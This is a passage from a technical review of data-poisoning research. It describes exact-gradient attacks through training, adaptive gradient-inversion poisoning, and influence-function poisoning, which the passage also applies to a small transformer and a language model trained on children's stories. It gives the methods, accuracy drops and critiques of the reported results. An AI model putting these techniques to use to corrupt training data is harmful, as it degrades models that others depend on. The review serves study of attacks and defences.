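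Muñoz-González and colleagues recovered the parameters of earlier steps by running the updates backwards, which introduces small errors. Engstrom and colleagues instead save a few states and replay training from them. Their algorithm, REPLAY, splits the run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then replays the last segment, splits it again, and continues until $k$ consecutive states fit in memory. For a run of $T$ steps, storage grows as $k\log_kT$, and the forward computation equals that of $1+\log_kT$ training runs. In the earlier example, with 25 million parameters and 10,000 steps, REPLAY with $k=10$ would store about 40 states, or 4 gigabytes instead of a terabyte, and do the forward computation of five training runs. The backward pass adds more, since differentiating a training step takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

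For standard training procedures, even the exact gradients were often infinite and generally useless for improving the data. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to how jagged the final loss can be as a function of the training data. Its slope at one point can be almost useless for predicting the loss a short distance away.

They measure this with three training runs, one on the original data, one on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and one on data shifted twice as far. The score depends on whether each parameter moves in the same direction in both halves of the shift. A parameter that rises by 0.2 in the first half and falls by 0.1 in the second lowers the score. Parameters that change more count more, and the score lies between $-1$ and $1$. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, several modifications raised the score but slightly lowered accuracy, including a wider network and a smaller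 scale for the network's outputs. Gradient ascent on the data then raised the victim's loss much more reliably.

With training smoothed in this way, the attacker could replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Each round of the attack trained a new network from random weights on reshuffled data, computed the exact gradient of the loss on held-out images, and moved the poisoned examples a small step along the sign of that gradient. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on the original data. Gradient canceling, the strongest earlier attack, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when it had to use valid images.

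The victim in this experiment used the smoothed training procedure, which a real attacker could not impose. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained a standard version of the network on the same poisoned data, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop about three quarters as large as the one with smoothed training.

The earlier resistance of deep networks to indiscriminate attacks must therefore have come at least partly from weak searches for poisoned data. But the attack by Lu and colleagues, which lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.5 points with 3% poisoned data, is not directly comparable. Their attacker kept the clean labels, whereas this one optimized the labels along with the pixels and could give each pixel any valid value. A person checking the data could notice such examples. The result also weakens the idea that exact influence fails only because the inverse Hessian is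 hard to compute, since a correct gradient through the entire training run was also of little use until the training procedure became smoother.

### Poisoned points that change during training

All the attacks described so far fix the poisoned data before the victim starts training. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), the attacker instead sees the victim's weights at every step and adds newly designed examples to each batch. The attacker does not see the clean examples in the batch and estimates their effect from a separate sample of the same kind of data.

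The idea comes from distributed learning, where many computers each compute a gradient and a server averages them. A dishonest participant can send any vector, such as one that reverses the average and makes the model worse with every step. A participant who can submit only data has to find an image whose gradient resembles that vector. Bouaziz and colleagues do this with gradient inversion, a technique others developed to reconstruct private training images from shared gradients. Such an image may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values to adjust, while the gradient has one entry for each of the network's parameters, usually far more.

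Another obstacle is that the poisoned gradients must be large. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the batch is poisoned, stopping progress requires an average poisoned gradient of $-(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the average clean one, which is 99 times as large at $\alpha=1\%$. This is more feasible late in training, when the network fits most clean images well and their average gradient is small, while a badly misclassified image still has a large one.

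Bouaziz and colleagues report that their attack reduced neural networks to the accuracy of random guessing with as little as 1% poisoned data. They also report success against a defence that averages only gradients close to one another. Poisoned images were less effective overall than arbitrary gradients, but the worst outcomes were equally severe. The result they call their strongest uses only valid images and labels.

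The attacker gains by adapting to the network as it changes. This doesn't help in the one-parameter example with 200 clean points, because the most harmful point to add is the one at $x=3$ for every positive slope. An adaptive attacker therefore adds the same point each time, and with 3% poisoned data the slope still settles at 0.87. Bouaziz and colleagues likewise note that poisoning and gradient attacks are equivalent for convex problems, and describe their own setting as a worst case. That setting fits a system that trains continuously on contributed data and reveals its weights. Someone who posts images on the web and waits for a company to collect them can't see the weights or keep adding data during training.

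### A return to influence functions

The most direct descendant of Koh and Liang's attack is the method of Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*. It keeps the perturbation influence and gives up only the exact Hessian. In its place, the attacker uses the damped Gauss-Newton matrix with the EKFAC approximation. Let $\hat G$ be this approximate matrix, $\rho$ the damping and $f$ the quantity that the attacker wants to raise, such as the log-probability of the wrong label. The attacker solves once for

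$$v=(\hat G+\rho I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta f(\theta),$$

which takes the place of $s$ in the earlier formula and serves every training image.

The experiments on images used a small residual network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. For each target, the attacker ranked the training images by upweighting influence and altered the 100 with the most negative scores. The victim then resumed from its state after the ninth epoch and trained for one epoch on the altered data. Rosser and colleagues describe the 100 chosen images as those whose removal would help the attacker most, although one of their formulas, which defines $f$ as a loss, would make their scores positive. Choosing images at random, or those with the most positive scores, worked much less well.

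They tested 200 images with each of the ten classes as the target label, for 2,000 runs in total. The probability of the target label rose in every run, by an average of 23 percentage points with a standard deviation of 28. The target label was the top prediction in 10% of runs before the attack and 37% afterwards. The starting figure is 10% because one of the ten labels tested for each image is always the one the model already predicts. In the other 1,800 runs, the attack changed the top prediction to the target label 547 times, or 30% of the time.

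Koh and Liang flipped 57% of their test predictions by altering a single training image. Their victim model had only two classes, 1,800 training images and frozen layers, all of which make the attack easier, so the difference between the two figures does not show that the approximation made the gradient worse.

Rosser and colleagues also compared their method with simpler ones in 50 runs each. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the change matters. Replacing the most influential training image with a mislabeled copy of the target had less effect than the influence-based changes. Replacing all 100 images with such copies had more, although the influence method matched it in some runs. Based on these results, they call their method competitive with inserting mislabeled copies. Its advantage is that it adds no false labels to the data.

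A figure caption in the paper calls the changes visually imperceptible, but the stated limit does not support this. Each pixel value may change by up to 1.0, on a scale the paper does not give. If values run from 0 to 1, a black pixel could turn white. The actual changes were probably much smaller, because the search took 50 steps of size 0.001. If each step used only the sign of the gradient, no value could move by more than 0.05. That is about 13 levels out of 255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would exceed the common benchmark's limit of 8, or about 3 levels if the images had been rescaled to unit variance, as is often done.

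The altered images transferred only weakly to another architecture. In 300 runs with a residual network and a simpler convolutional one, images designed on the convolutional network affected the residual one more than the reverse. For some pairs of classes, the target's probability rose by 20 to 50 percentage points. But the published comparison shows the best result for each pair of classes, so it makes the method look more effective than it typically was.

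### Altering text

Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts, so Rosser and colleagues began with a simplified case. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to encrypt text by shifting every letter a given number of places. To try to make the network apply a different shift from the one requested, they altered 100 of the 30,000 training examples. They did this by directly changing the vectors that represent the characters inside the network, which they acknowledge a real attacker could not do.

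The wrong shift became more likely, but the network stayed confident in the right one. In 1,517 runs covering every pair of shifts for alphabets of 26 and 29 letters, the attack worked better on some pairs than on others. With 26 letters, it worked better when the difference between the two shifts shared a factor with 26. Networks often solve this kind of arithmetic with periodic patterns. Rosser and colleagues infer that the attack strengthens patterns the network has already learned, though two alphabets are limited evidence for this.

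They then trained a language model with about 8 million parameters on 2.1 million short children's stories. The attacker wanted it to prefer one animal's name where another belonged. The changes had to be real text, so the search replaced about 19 words or word pieces in each of 100 stories, roughly 10% of each text. The victim retrained on the last 64,000 stories. Across 90 combinations of animals, the probability of the intended animal rose more than that of the eight others, and the difference was small but statistically significant. The intended animal overtook the correct one at only about 0.1% of the relevant positions, so the attack almost never changed what the model would write. Changing every tenth word may also be easier to notice than changing a pixel by a few levels.

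### How long the effect lasts

In the image experiments, the victim starts its final epoch from the attacker's own network, so the two match exactly at first and have little time to diverge. Rosser and colleagues varied the starting point from the ninth epoch back to the beginning and found that the effect generally shrank as the retraining got longer. They conclude that there is no good evidence that attacks of this kind would survive a full training run.

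This pattern fits Bae and colleagues' argument that the damped formula describes a short continuation of training. Even with approximate curvature, the influence gradient was accurate enough to move all 2,000 predictions in the right direction near the network on which the attacker computed it. Over a complete training run, the network can leave the region where that gradient is accurate. A more accurate inverse Hessian would not change this, and gradient matching succeeds against new networks without using curvature.

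Part of the difference may come from how each attacker prepares for an unknown victim. *MetaPoison* averages over 24 networks at different stages of training, and *Witches' Brew* relies on random augmentation and repeated restarts. Rosser and colleagues computed each change from one snapshot of one network, so their results leave open whether an influence gradient averaged over many networks would last longer.
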